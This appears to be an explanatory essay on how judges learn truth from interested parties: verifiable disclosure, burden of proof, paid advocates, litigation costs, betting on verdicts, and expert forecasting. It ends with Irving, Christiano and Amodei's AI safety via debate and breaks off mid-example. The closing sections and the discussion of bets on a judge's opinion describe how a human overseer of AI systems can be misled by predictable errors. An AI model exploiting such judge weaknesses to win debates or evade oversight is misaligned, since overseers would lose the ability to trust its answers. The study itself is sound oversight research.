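Lies do limited harm if somebody can check them. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a single speaker who can say anything to a listener who can check only one fact. Suppose there are three facts, and Bob, the speaker, deserves to win if at least two favour him. The best rule for Carole, the listener, is to ask him to name two that do, then check one of them at random. If only one fact favours him, he names it along with a false one, and Carole misses the lie half the time. The expected number of mistakes, summed over the eight possible combinations of facts, is 1.5, compared with at least two for any rule that doesn't use chance. If Ann were present and knew the facts, she could point to the false claim every time, and Carole would make no mistakes.

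In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023) tested games of this type in the laboratory. Each message had two parts, and at most one could be verified. They found that evidence helped the receiver.

Arguments of unequal weight cause more trouble. Suppose fact 1 counts three times as much as each of the others. If Carole follows the table of replies, she decides wrongly in nine of the 32 states. She would be wrong in only two if she ignored the other facts and sided with whoever could show fact 1.

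The random ranking can fail even more badly because it depends only on how many arguments each side has. If the 8 cases were strong enough to outweigh the 32, the politician would choose the wrong side more than 99% of the time. An economist could also gain an advantage by splitting one case into several. The method therefore suits debates where the pieces of evidence are comparable and the debaters can't inflate their number.

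*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) examines debates in which the judge can't verify any argument. Suppose Carole asks two people how many months the novelist needs, and every answer from 0 to 100 is equally likely to be true. One is an expert who knows the answer, and the other is a quack who knows nothing. Both know who is who, and each wants only to be chosen. Carole's own estimate is never off by more than 15 months.

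In the best equilibrium for Carole, the expert tells the truth and the quack picks a number at random. If only one answer is within 15 months of her estimate, she knows it came from the expert. If both are, she has no reason to think either speaker is more likely to be the expert. But if she chose by tossing a coin, the quack would prefer a moderate answer like 50, which has a 30% chance of being close enough to her estimate, compared with 15% for 100. So she favours the more extreme answer just enough to make every number equally attractive to the quack, which also keeps the expert honest.

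Carole then chooses the quack 13.5% of the time. If her estimate could be wrong by as much as 50 months, she would choose him a third of the time. Hörner and Onuchic prove that she can't improve on this by committing to a rule or by holding a longer debate, if she must choose one of the two. They can contradict each other but can't show her any evidence. In the debate over five facts, it helped to hear Ann after Bob because she replied with a fact that Carole could see for herself.

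## Parties with unequal stakes, evidence or means

Ann and Bob knew the same things in the debates over five facts, but most disputants know different things. A manufacturer usually knows more about its product than the customer who sues it, has more at stake and can hire better lawyers. Even so, a judge can learn a surprising amount from a single interested party if she draws the right conclusion from what it doesn't disclose.

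### What a judge can infer from silence

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with boxes each containing between 0 and 100 apples. He knows how many are in each box and can write the number on it or leave the box blank. He can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards and hold him to his label.

If a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, buyers at first assume an unlabelled box holds the average, 50. Sellers with more than 50 apples then gain by labelling their boxes. The remaining unlabelled boxes hold 25 on average, so sellers with more than 25 label theirs too. This continues until buyers assume an unlabelled box is empty. By the same reasoning, a label that promises at least six apples means exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. Grossman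 concludes that even a monopolist who will never see his customers again can't mislead rational buyers. Under these assumptions, a law against lying makes a separate duty to disclose unnecessary.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and works on commission. If the buyer responds sensibly to every possible report, the salesman reveals everything that matters to the purchase. In another version, the buyer has time for only a few pieces, so the salesman can show his best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of these. So if Bob may show Carole only three of ten readers' reports on the novelist's last book, and they give it marks of 9, 8 and 8, she should assume that none of the other seven gave it more than 8.

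### When silence may be innocent

Milgrom points out that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Few judges can. Suppose each apple seller has counted his apples with probability p, and one who hasn't counted can't prove it. Buyers should then assume that an unlabelled box contains

100 × √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

apples, and sellers who know they have fewer than that stay silent. If p is one half, the figure is about 41. Out of every 100 sellers, 50 haven't counted and have 50 apples on average, while about 21 are hiding a count that averages 21, and the average of the two groups together is 41. Scepticism returns slowly as p rises. Even if 99% of sellers have counted, those with fewer than nine apples can still hide among the few who haven't.

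A party can also disclose good news while withholding bad news. In a chapter of Herlem (2017), *Three Stories on Influence*, Olivier Herlem and Otto Swank describe a drug company that knows both how well its drug works and how harmful the side effects are. They cite the painkiller rofecoxib, which US regulators approved in 1999 and its manufacturer, Merck, withdrew in 2004 over concerns about cardiovascular risks. By then, doctors had prescribed it to about 80 million people. Litigation showed that Merck had withheld information about those risks. Herlem and Swank also cite a review of trials of approved antidepressants, in which 37 of 38 studies with positive results were published, but only 3 of 36 with negative results were.

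A regulator may approve a drug even when it knows that the company is hiding something. Suppose benefits and side effects each get a score from −10 to 10, with every value equally likely. The regulator wants to approve the drug if the total is at least 6, and the company wants approval if it is at least 1. The company proves a score of 5 for benefits and doesn't disclose the score for side effects. The regulator can infer that the hidden score is at least −4, since otherwise even the company wouldn't want approval. The hidden score is then 3 on average, so the expected total is 8 and the regulator approves. In 36% of such cases the true total is below 6. Herlem and Swank show that the regulator avoids these mistakes in an equilibrium where it demands evidence on both aspects, and they recommend scepticism about every uncertain aspect of a drug. But this requires the company to believe that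 the regulator will refuse a drug even when its expected total is high enough for approval.

### What an opponent adds

A sceptical judge has to know what the party wants and what evidence it could have had. If she doesn't, an opponent can partly make up for it. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) compares a sophisticated judge with an unsophisticated one, who learns only what somebody shows her. The sophisticated judge may not need competing parties if she also knows enough about the issue and the parties' preferences. For the unsophisticated judge, competition is enough if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. As Gentzkow and Kamenica put this condition, at least one party must want the judge to know the truth, whatever it is.

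If Ann and Bob both have the full file and want opposite rulings, every fact in it helps one of them, so Carole can learn the facts by reading what they give her. But neither will volunteer evidence that both their forecasting records are terrible. Carole will learn of it only if she asks why neither has mentioned a record. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition isn't generally enough for an unsophisticated judge, and that in some settings a judge needs both competition and scepticism.

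### Who should lose when nobody proves anything

The burden of proof settles cases in which neither side presents decisive evidence. *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) studies an arbitrator who can't verify how much either party knows, so the parties are no longer forced to disclose what they know. A party's silence can still be informative, because one side may be more likely than the other to have had evidence.

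Suppose Carole thinks the novelist is equally likely to have a finished draft or not. Bob, who knows the novelist's agent, has an 80% chance of learning the answer, and Ann has a 40% chance. Each can prove what they learn, but both want to win, so they show only proof that helps their own side. The table gives the results for 100 cases.

| | One side proves it | Nobody proves anything |
|---|---|---|
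| **There is a draft** | 40 (Bob) | 10 |
| **There is no draft** | 20 (Ann) | 30 |

When both are silent, there is a draft in only 10 of 40 cases, or 25%. Carole should therefore rule against Bob, which makes her wrong in 10 cases out of 100. Ruling against Ann would make her wrong in 30, and tossing a coin would make her wrong in 20. The burden of proof should fall on the side that was more likely to have evidence, unless Carole started out more than 75% sure that there was a draft.

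If the arbitrator is awarding money, she can adjust the amount instead. Suppose the house owes the novelist 100 if there is a draft and nothing otherwise. After silence, she should award 25, or about 14 if Bob's chance of learning the answer were 90%. Shin derives a simple rule of this kind, in which the arbitrator's probabilities depend on how well informed each side is likely to be.

Now suppose Carole investigates alone, with a 60% chance of learning the answer, the average of Ann's and Bob's. In the 40 cases out of 100 where she learns nothing, she has to guess and is wrong in 20, twice as many as when she hears Ann and Bob. She can't infer anything from her own failure to find evidence, because it is equally likely whether or not there is a draft, but she can count Bob's failure to show anything against him. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) proves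 that the adversarial procedure is strictly better for this reason, even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties.

The argument depends heavily on the words "on average". In the example, hearing the parties has no advantage if each has a 60% chance of learning the answer, because their silence then favours neither. If Carole could follow up both Bob's leads and Ann's, she would learn the answer 88% of the time and make only six mistakes. The argument is against an investigator who knows no more than a typical party, and is much weaker against a tribunal that can make both parties hand over everything.

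A burden of proof also affects how hard people look for evidence. Suppose only Bob can investigate, and if a draft exists, a search would prove it 80% of the time. Carole starts 60% sure that there is one. If Bob expects her to pay the advance when he shows nothing, he won't search, and she will be wrong in 40 cases out of 100. If he has to prove his case, he searches, and she is wrong in 12. But if she starts 90% sure, the same burden raises her mistakes from 10 to 18, and when he shows nothing, she has to refuse the advance even though she still thinks a draft is 64% likely. Stephenson's *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design* describes this as a frequent and often unavoidable trade-off in law between making the best use of information and encouraging people to gather it.

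### Paying someone to look on both sides

If Carole hires investigators, she has to decide what to pay them for. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why hiring two partisans can be better than hiring one neutral person. In the model, as restated in *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), the decision maker can only promise payments that depend on her decision, because outsiders can check what she decided more easily than what evidence she received or how hard anyone worked.

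Suppose Carole can pay the full advance, refuse it, or offer a small trial advance. There may be proof in favour of paying and proof in favour of refusing. Looking for either takes effort worth 6 to the searcher and succeeds 40% of the time. If both kinds turn up, Carole makes the same decision as she would with no proof.

| Proof found | Carole's decision | Neutral investigator earns | Ann earns | Bob earns |
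|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Trial advance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For paying only | Full advance | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| For refusing only | Refusal | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Both | Trial advance | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the neutral investigator looks for one kind of proof, he expects to earn 0.4 × 25 = 10, which leaves 4 after effort. If he looks for both, he has a 48% chance of finding exactly one, so he expects to earn 12, which only covers his effort. He therefore looks on one side only. Carole would have to raise the bonus to 75 before he would commit to both searches, and she would pay 36 on average for work worth 12. If searches succeeded at least half the time, no bonus would be enough, because a second search would be at least as likely to cancel a discovery as to provide one.

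If he can stop after one search, no bonus is large enough at any success rate, because once he has found something, looking further can only lose him the bonus. If Carole rewarded the trial advance more highly than the other decisions, he could earn the reward by doing nothing. If she paid more for one kind of proof than for the other, he would look only for the better-paid kind.

Ann and Bob don't have this problem if Ann looks only for reasons to refuse and Bob only for reasons to pay. Each wins by finding proof when the other doesn't, which happens 24% of the time, so a bonus of 25 for winning just makes up for the effort of searching. Carole pays an average of 12 in bonuses for both searches.

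The drawback is that if Ann comes across proof for paying while looking for something else, she will hide it, and 60% of the time Bob won't find it himself. But a neutral investigator on this bonus scheme would also have a reason to hide evidence. If he found both kinds of proof, he would hide one to collect 25, and Carole would make an extreme decision when she should have offered the trial advance. Beniers and colleagues exclude this problem from their version by assuming that nobody can conceal evidence.

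### Taking turns and taking sides

Beniers and colleagues also consider a longer search, in which one advocate may succeed before the other. Suppose each kind of proof exists with probability 0.5, and a search finds existing proof 80% of the time. The first search succeeds 40% of the time, but a second search after a failure succeeds only 13% of the time, because the failure makes it more likely that there is nothing to find. If Bob finds proof early, Ann gives up, because the most she could achieve is to bring Carole back to the trial advance, which earns Ann nothing.

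To keep both searching, Carole has to pay each 45 for a trial advance and 90 for the decision they argue for. Each then earns 45 on average for effort worth 9.6. She can save money by having Bob search first and setting Ann's bonus after seeing what he found. If Bob has found proof, Ann gets 15 for bringing the decision back to the trial advance, and if he hasn't, she gets 15 for a refusal. Bob's bonus can stay at 25, and neither earns more than the effort is worth. But if each searches only once, Carole misses 20% of the proof that exists instead of 4%. If they take turns but each may search twice, each earns a surplus of 12 instead of about 35, and the process takes twice as long. Many European governments prepare budgets in this order, with spending ministries first making the case for more money and the finance ministry then looking for cuts.

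An advocate who cares about the outcome needs less pay. If Ann already values a refusal at 10, Carole can cut Ann's bonus from 25 to 15. *Partisan Advocates* finds that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial agents, especially when each argues for one side. It extends the analysis to contracts that pay for information as well as decisions. A difference of opinion can have a similar effect, as it did for the general's adviser. Herlem also finds that when one aspect of a decision is much more uncertain than the other, two advocates do better than a single partisan who reports on both.

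The case for advocates is therefore largely about motivation, and it doesn't apply to analysts who would search both sides anyway because they want Carole to get the answer right. Palumbo (2000), in *Decision Rules and Optimal Delegation of Information Acquisition*, adds that the choice depends on how freely the judge can decide. A judge with wide discretion can respond flexibly to the evidence, but interested parties then have to gather it.

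### More money, more at stake, more time

So far, each side has searched as much as its incentives made worthwhile, but in a lawsuit one side may be unable to afford that. *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation* (Parisi, 2002) treats a lawsuit as a contest where both sides spend money to win a prize. In the simplest such contest, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If a novelist and a publisher fight over a prize of 100, each does best to spend 25, so together they spend half the prize.

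If the novelist can afford only 4, the publisher does best to spend 16 and wins 80% of the time. Unequal stakes can have the same effect even when neither party is short of money. If losing would cost the publisher 400 because other authors would then bring similar claims, it spends 64, the novelist spends 16, and the publisher again wins 80% of the time. None of these figures depends on who is right. If the judge's own inquiry determined half of the outcome, two equal parties would each spend only 12.5. Parisi's analysis likewise associates adversarial procedure with higher spending.

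Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that the adversarial procedure can always provide a given level of justice at a lower social cost. The inquisitorial procedure may still be better, because the state controls everything that goes into the investigation. Under the adversarial procedure, how much defendants can investigate depends mainly on their wealth, which can lead to large inequalities.

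Money also affects what evidence the judge sees. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a court that relies on each side's most favourable piece of evidence with one that averages a neutral sample, and finds that neither is always better. Suppose expert valuations of a manuscript are spread evenly between 0 and 100. If each side commissions nine and shows only the most favourable, the court sees about 90 and 10, and the midpoint is the correct 50. If the author can pay for 19 and the publisher for only four, the court sees about 95 and 20, and the midpoint rises to 57.5. A judge who knew how many valuations each side had commissioned could correct for the difference, so she should ask how many there were even if she has no time to read them all.

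Complete disclosure doesn't remove every difficulty. In Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), *Adversarial Decision-Making*, both sides and the court know all the evidence, and each side proposes an interpretation of it. If the court can always tell which interpretation fits better, both sides propose the best one, since any exaggeration would let the opponent win with a more moderate claim. A court that makes mistakes gives both sides a reason to exaggerate. In the model, if the evidence is twice as likely under Ann's interpretation as under Bob's, she wins with probability

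2^λ / (2^λ + 1),

where λ measures how well the court can tell the difference. She wins half the time if λ is 0, two thirds of the time if it is 1, and eight ninths if it is 3. When credibility falls off more slowly in one direction than in the other, the two sides exaggerate by different amounts, and the decision is biased towards the more extreme and less likely interpretation. The bias disappears as the evidence accumulates or the court gets better at judging it.

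In *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, Emons and Fluet (2009) model parties who can misrepresent the evidence at a cost. In the equilibrium they describe, the two sides never both testify. One side testifies when the evidence is strongly in its favour, and neither does when the evidence is close to what the arbiter already expected. Either the adversarial or the inquisitorial procedure can be better, depending on the circumstances.

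Delay favours the party better able to wait, as it did among the jurors. Suppose the novelist has an 80% chance of winning 100 in a trial next year, but needs money so badly that 100 next year is worth only 50 to him now. He will accept any settlement above 40, although his case is worth 80 to someone who can wait. The publisher can therefore gain from asking for an adjournment even if it has no more evidence to find. A judge could remove much of this advantage by ordering an interim payment or charging interest at a rate that reflects the novelist's need.

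### What judges do with silence in the laboratory

Shin's case for the adversarial procedure relies on the judge working out what each side's silence means. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, tested this by observing how people divided the money at stake when the proceedings did not reveal the decisive facts. The participants didn't reason as Shin's arbitrator does. Those who decided under an adversarial procedure were also more inclined to split the money equally than those who decided under an inquisitorial one.

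An equal split is wrong when one side was more likely to have had evidence. In the example of the draft, it gives the novelist 50 instead of 25 after silence. If Carole has to choose a winner and treats silence as a tie, she is wrong in 20 cases out of 100, as many as if she had investigated alone. She would not have to infer anything from silence if a written rule settled who loses when nobody proves anything, but whoever writes the rule has to know which side is more likely to have the evidence.

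People's preferences between adversarial and inquisitorial procedures are poor evidence on this point. *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* (Crombag, 2003) reports that experimental subjects consistently prefer adversarial procedures, whichever kind their own country uses. But a party may like presenting its own case even if the judge draws the wrong conclusion from what it leaves out.

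## Wagers on the verdict and the rationing of a judge's time

A judge may spend hours reaching a ruling that both sides could have predicted. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed saving that time by having the disputants bet on what the judge would conclude after a full hearing. She can then use their odds to decide which hearings to skip. Christiano had in mind a person overseeing very intelligent machines, where the person's time would be far scarcer than the machines', but the procedure works the same way between people.

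### Betting on a ruling

Suppose Alice argues that raising the minimum wage would be a cost-effective way to reduce poverty, Bob argues that it would not, and each wants to convince Judy. The procedure has four steps.

1. Alice and Bob each name the worst odds at which they would bet that Judy, after hearing everything, would side with them.
2. If their odds meet, Judy adopts the probability they imply and hears nothing. For example, if Alice will risk $3 to win $1 and Bob will risk only $1 to win $3, both think Alice has a 75% chance of convincing her.
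3. If both accept odds that can't both be fair, Judy raises the stakes until either their odds meet or the gap is large enough to pay for her time.
4. If the gap is large enough, she takes both bets, hears the case and settles up.

Suppose each debater is willing to risk $2 to win $1, so each claims at least a two-thirds chance of winning. Judy bets against both.

| | Alice | Bob | Judy |
|---|---|---|---|
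| **Judy sides with Alice** | +$1 | −$2 | +$1 |
| **Judy sides with Bob** | −$2 | +$1 | +$1 |

Judy earns $1 either way, so the money gives her no reason to favour one side. If hearing the case is worth $100 of her time, she multiplies the stakes by 100. In general, if Alice's odds imply a probability p that she will win and Bob's imply a probability q that he will, and the loser's and winner's stakes would buy a prize of S at those odds, Judy earns

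(p + q − 1) × S.

Here p and q are both 2/3, so she needs a prize of $300, for which each disputant puts up $200.

Because Judy keeps the gap between the stakes and the prize, Alice and Bob have a reason to settle the matter themselves. If each is 60% confident of winning, the prize must be $500 for Judy to earn her $100, so each has to risk $300 to win $200. Whoever wins, together they lose $100. If an expert could tell them for $30 how Judy would rule, they would save $70 between them. They could also do more research, pay Judy for her opinion on one key issue, or talk to her friends, though talking to her friends would teach them only about Judy, not about the minimum wage.

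### Betting on the steps of an argument

A bet on the entire question saves Judy one hearing at most. She can save much more time if Alice and Bob also bet on the claims they make along the way. Suppose Alice summarizes a study of wages in one paragraph, and Bob replies that the study is too flawed to use. They bet on which statement Judy would find the more helpful summary if she examined the study. If their odds match, she uses those odds in the main argument. Otherwise she collects the difference between their odds and examines the study, which can involve further claims and bets.

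Judy has to interpret each claim as she would have at the start. If Bob calls an algorithm efficient, he can't win by explaining later that "efficient" has a technical meaning, unless she would have taken it that way. Without this rule, a debater could make a misleading statement and defend it with a definition.

For long arguments, Christiano replaces dollars with attention points, each worth perhaps one minute of Judy's time. Judy hands out as many points as she has minutes available and hears a dispute only if the gap exceeds the minutes it will take. A debater who runs out of points can't make more claims. Someone still has to estimate how long each hearing will take. Judy could do this herself, or Alice and Bob could do it through another bet.

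The stakes have to be small compared with the pool of points, or luck will decide who runs out of points. With N comparable claims, Christiano suggests that no stake should exceed about 1/√N of the pool. The square root appears because luck typically moves a debater's winnings about √N stakes away from zero over N even bets. At Christiano's limit, that is about the entire pool.

Suppose Judy has 600 minutes and the argument contains 100 claims, so the limit is 60 points per claim. If each stake roughly matches the minutes needed to check its claim, checking all 100 claims at the limit would take 6,000 minutes, ten times what she has. With stakes at a quarter of the limit, luck typically moves only 150 points, but checking every claim would take only 1,500 minutes, so the bets save less time. If each claim rests on its own argument, the saving multiplies at every level.

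In Christiano's example, two experts, Alice and Bob, disagree before a judge, Judy, about how many trees there are in North America. Both experts know the answer, and Judy knows nothing about it. Suppose Alice lies about the total. Bob asks for separate figures for Canada, the United States and Mexico, at least one of which must also be false. He challenges that one. If it is the United States, they divide the country at the Mississippi, and they keep dividing until they disagree about a single hill, where Judy can count the trees. If each step halves the area, 30 steps are enough to find one hill among a billion. Alice can foresee this, so she shouldn't bet much on the lie. Recursive debates without bets rely on the same way of narrowing a dispute.

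Real experts would know different things and combine several methods of estimating the total. Alice might then be only 70% sure of winning an argument about Canada. If she and Bob agree on a figure, Judy can use it; otherwise, they bet on their remaining disagreement.

### What the odds can hide

When stakes are small, the odds a disputant accepts are weak evidence of what they believe. Alice might risk ten cents to win one, which implies 91% confidence, even if she thinks she has only a 50% chance of winning. She expects to lose 4.5 cents, which may be worth it to her to influence Judy. Judy therefore raises the stakes. If both disputants exaggerate their confidence to 91%, she covers her $100 once each is risking about $111 to win $11. Each then expects to lose $50, so in effect they split the cost of the hearing.

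Exaggeration does more harm when the other side can't afford to bet much against it. Suppose Alice claims 90%, and Bob thinks the probability is 50% but has only $50. The most Judy can earn from their disagreement is $40, so she neither hears the case nor gets odds that both accept. Their dispute is also a market with only two traders. In an experiment by Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi, cited by Wüthrich, York and Parkes, manipulated prices in prediction markets persisted for 60 days, especially where there were few traders and little trading.

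Even honest bettors can look less confident than they are. If each doubling of someone's wealth matters equally to them, a common assumption about risk aversion, a person with $150,000 should bet $100,000 at even odds only if they are more than 68% sure of winning, while a person with $10 million needs to be only 50.3% sure. Giving both sides the same number of attention points removes this inequality, at least if they can't buy more. But a debater who cares about only one claim may spend every point on it, since leftover points are worthless outside the argument. Christiano expects the system to work best for people who often argue about similar topics.

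A more basic problem is that Alice and Bob are betting on Judy's opinion. Suppose Alice has a misleading chart that would convince four judges out of five, and Bob knows this. They settle on odds of 80%, and Judy becomes 80% confident in a false claim without seeing the chart. Better bettors make this worse because they predict her mistakes more accurately. Bob can dispute the chart in a separate bet, but he will win only if Judy would understand what is wrong with it. A bet on the facts would reward him for being right even if she wouldn't understand why, but it needs an outcome that somebody will eventually observe, and a claim about what is cost-effective may never have one.

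### Paying experts for their reasons

When the outcome will eventually be known, a judge can pay people for making her forecast more accurate. In *Tell Me Why*, Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025) design such a system for experts who arrive one at a time. Each expert sees all the earlier reports and gives a supervisor a probability, with or without an explanation. The supervisor then updates her own forecast. Once the outcome is known, she earns the logarithm of the probability she gave it (a proper scoring rule), and each expert earns the amount by which their report changed her score.

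Suppose an expert's evidence moves the supervisor's probability for an event from 0.5 to 0.7. If the event happens, the expert earns ln(0.7/0.5), or about 0.34. If it doesn't, the expert loses 0.51. An expert who believes the probability is 0.7 expects to earn 0.08. But the expert earns the same by stating the number alone, because a supervisor who trusts the report will adopt it either way, so the effort of writing an explanation goes unrewarded.

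The supervisor needs the explanations because experts often rely on the same sources. Like Abigail and Benjamin, who didn't know whether they had seen the same coin flip, she can't tell from credences alone how much of the evidence is new. In the model, if any two experts share half of what they know, any number of experts who give only credences are worth no more than two independent ones. Explanations let each new expert separate what is new from what earlier experts have already used. With the same overlap, three experts who explain themselves are worth at least 1.75 independent ones, compared with 1.5 if they give only credences.

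Srinivasan and colleagues solve this by having the supervisor commit to ignoring any report without an explanation, so an expert who gives only a number earns nothing. If explaining takes $10 worth of effort and each expert moves the forecast as in the example, the principal, who funds the system, has to pay about $122 per point of score to make explaining worthwhile. They prove that honest reports with explanations are then an equilibrium.

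The commitment is hard to keep, because a supervisor who has just heard a useful number would do better to use it. The basic version also gives experts no strict incentive to explain themselves truthfully, since any explanation consistent with their credence earns the same reward. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore propose also rewarding each expert for the accuracy of later forecasts, because a false explanation would make those forecasts less accurate.

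For questions whose answer never comes out, one proposal is that the principal read the reports herself and that her final opinion be used in place of the truth. This brings back the main weakness of Christiano's bets. The proposed remedy is to end the process with only a small probability after each report, so that an expert who misleads the principal must expect many others to correct her before she settles accounts. This helps only if later experts notice the error and the principal understands the correction.

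The system also takes more of a reader's time than Christiano's, since somebody has to read every explanation. When there are too many for one person to read, Srinivasan and colleagues would divide the experts into groups, and each group's supervisor would pass on one forecast and one combined explanation. With 1,000 experts in groups of ten, and their supervisors also in groups of ten, the person at the top reads only ten reports. They suggest using language models as supervisors, which wouldn't need paying. They have not yet tested the system on real experts.

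### Experts who want a particular decision

Srinivasan and colleagues assume that experts care only about their pay, but Alice and Bob also care about what Judy decides. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, prove that when experts care about the decision, no system of payments can guarantee that the decision is the one their honest beliefs call for, unless it ignores their reports altogether.

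In their example, a city plans to spend $30 million on flood barriers, plus $1 million for every percentage point in 20 experts' average forecast of the risk of a severe flood within five years. It has $5 million to pay the experts, using a rule that in this case works like the Brier score. An expert who says 90% earns about $125,000 if the flood happens and $50,000 if it doesn't.

Suppose one expert also gains $1,000 for every million the city spends. By overstating the risk by six percentage points, this expert raises the spending by $300,000 and gains $300, but expects to lose only $150 in payments for accuracy. Under a proper scoring rule of this kind, the expected loss from a false report grows with the square of the error, while the gain from influencing the decision grows in proportion to the error, so a small enough lie is always profitable. Doubling the city's budget for experts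 would halve this expert's overstatement but not eliminate it.

For decisions like this one, Wüthrich and colleagues show that the largest distortion is roughly proportional to

γℓ² / βn,

where γ is the total strength of the experts' outside interests, β is the budget for paying them, ℓ is how strongly the decision responds to the average forecast, and n is the number of experts. Spreading influence over more experts helps, but a decision that responds twice as strongly is about four times as vulnerable. All-or-nothing decisions are worse still. If the city builds a barrier only when the forecast passes a threshold, then however large its budget and however weak the outside interests, there are beliefs for which its decision will be off by at least a sixteenth of the jump.

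Their payment rule rewards accuracy most where the forecasts most affect the decision. It does better against bribes than against experts' own interests, because a briber has to make a profit. Suppose a construction company earns 5% of what the city spends and offers one expert $1,000 for every million spent. The expert's lie earns the company $15,000, but the bribe costs it at least $30,000, because it also has to pay for the $30 million the city would have spent anyway. Wüthrich and colleagues calculate that a budget of $100 million is enough to rule out bribery with one expert, $5 million with 20, and $1 million with 100. They acknowledge that experts who each earn less may put less work into their forecasts.

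Debaters before a judge are the hardest case for this approach, because there are usually only two and each wants a particular ruling even without a bribe.

### The $100,000 debate on the origin of Covid-19

Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim, a project that uses probability calculations to assess disputed questions. He offered to bet $100,000 on any of its conclusions and, where the answer might never be known, to let judges accepted by both sides decide after a debate. One conclusion was that the virus that causes Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. Peter Miller, a programmer who thought it had passed naturally from animals to people, took the bet. The blogger Scott Alexander, who held the stakes for a fee of $1,000, describes what happened in *Practically-A-Book Review* (2024).

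Rootclaim's standard terms require each side to deposit its stake in advance. Wilf and Miller chose two judges from among volunteers: Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur trained in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician who had worked on viruses. Each judge received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work, including some 15 hours of debate. The debaters paid these fees on top of their $100,000 stakes. If they split the fees evenly, each risked $105,000 to win $95,000, and so had to be more than 52.5% sure of winning to expect a profit. This is Christiano's gap in practice, except that the fees were fixed in advance and the bet didn't save the judges any time.

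The debate had three sessions, on the early cases, the genetics of the virus and how to weigh the evidence. In each, both sides presented their cases and then took questions from the judges and each other. The biotech entrepreneur Yuri Deigin argued Rootclaim's side in the session on genetics. Both judges ruled for Miller, in written decisions of about 10,000 and 30,000 words.

Miller's reasoning before the debate shows how a bet on judges differs from a bet on the facts. He was more than 90% sure of a natural origin but gave each judge only an 80% chance of agreeing with him. If their votes were independent, he had a 4% chance of losing both. He most feared being too anxious to argue well. The stake was a large part of his savings, while Wilf had sold a company for $169 million, so Miller's willingness to bet was much stronger evidence of confidence than Wilf's.

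Spectators also distinguished the two questions. A prediction market on who would win started at 70% for Wilf and swung towards Miller as the videos came out. A market on whether the virus came from a laboratory fell only from about 70% to 60%. Bettors may have thought Miller was the better debater without thinking he was right, though Alexander notes that many people in the second market may not have watched the debate.

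Wilf accepted that he had lost but not that he was wrong, and Rootclaim afterwards raised its probability of a laboratory origin. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, Wilf (2024) objects that his side had deliberately moderated its numbers to allow for errors in its own reasoning, while Miller's were extreme. He argues that when the judges couldn't tell who was right, they took something like an average, which favoured Miller. A judge who averages does reward exaggeration, as Carole would if she averaged Ann's and Bob's figures. But both judges treated their calculations as secondary. Stansifer doubted that such a calculation was appropriate, and van Treuren had reached the same answer without one. Alexander later explained in *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* that Miller had not meant his most extreme odds seriously.

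Wilf also thought Miller's memory and quickness had counted for too much. He wanted future debates to be written, with more frequent feedback from the judges so that the debaters could correct misunderstandings early. Alexander sympathized with both ideas but doubted they would have changed this result. Most of the points Wilf lost concerned specific evidence, such as supposed cases from before the first known outbreak, and a slower format would also have given Miller more time to prepare.

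The central disagreement was about a market in Wuhan that sold live wild animals, where many of the earliest known cases occurred. Miller argued that only one resident in 10,000 worked there, so an outbreak from the laboratory would have had about that chance of surfacing first among its vendors. Wilf replied that a crowded indoor market had at least a 1% chance of being the site of the first visible cluster, and that even a natural outbreak would have had less than a 3% chance of starting there. On his figures, the market multiplies the odds of a natural origin by at most 3. Alexander started with a factor of 10,000 and came down to 500 after discussing it with Wilf. In *COVID origins debate*, a reply to Alexander, Wilf (2024) complains that Alexander had not taken enough time to examine Rootclaim's analysis.

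The debate moved Alexander from about even odds to 90% for a natural origin, and a group of experienced forecasters who studied the question around the same time settled on 75%. The debate did not end the wider dispute. *Evidence and Echoes* (Kerrissey and Tofel, 2025), a Harvard teaching case, says that people came to widely acknowledge a laboratory origin as quite possible.

Under Christiano's system of betting on separate claims, Wilf could have conceded many of the details and saved the judges' time for the dispute over whether the factor was 3 or 500. He would still have been betting on how two judges would estimate that factor.

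## Debates about claims too large for the judge to check

When Alice lied about the number of trees in North America, Bob could narrow the lie down to one hill, where Judy could count the trees herself. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using this kind of narrowing to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge unaided. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a person decides which system gave the most true, useful information. Nobody assigns them sides, so both may give the same answer, but only one can win. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test.

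"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a judge asking where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska, and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If both debaters always choose their best available reply, the judge can learn the right answer from this one line of argument, without hearing all the others.

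### One sale in a million

Suppose Carole's publishing house made 1,048,576 sales last year, and an author's bonus depends on how many were ebooks. Ann says 400,000. Bob has checked the records and knows the figure is 390,000, but Carole doesn't have time to count.

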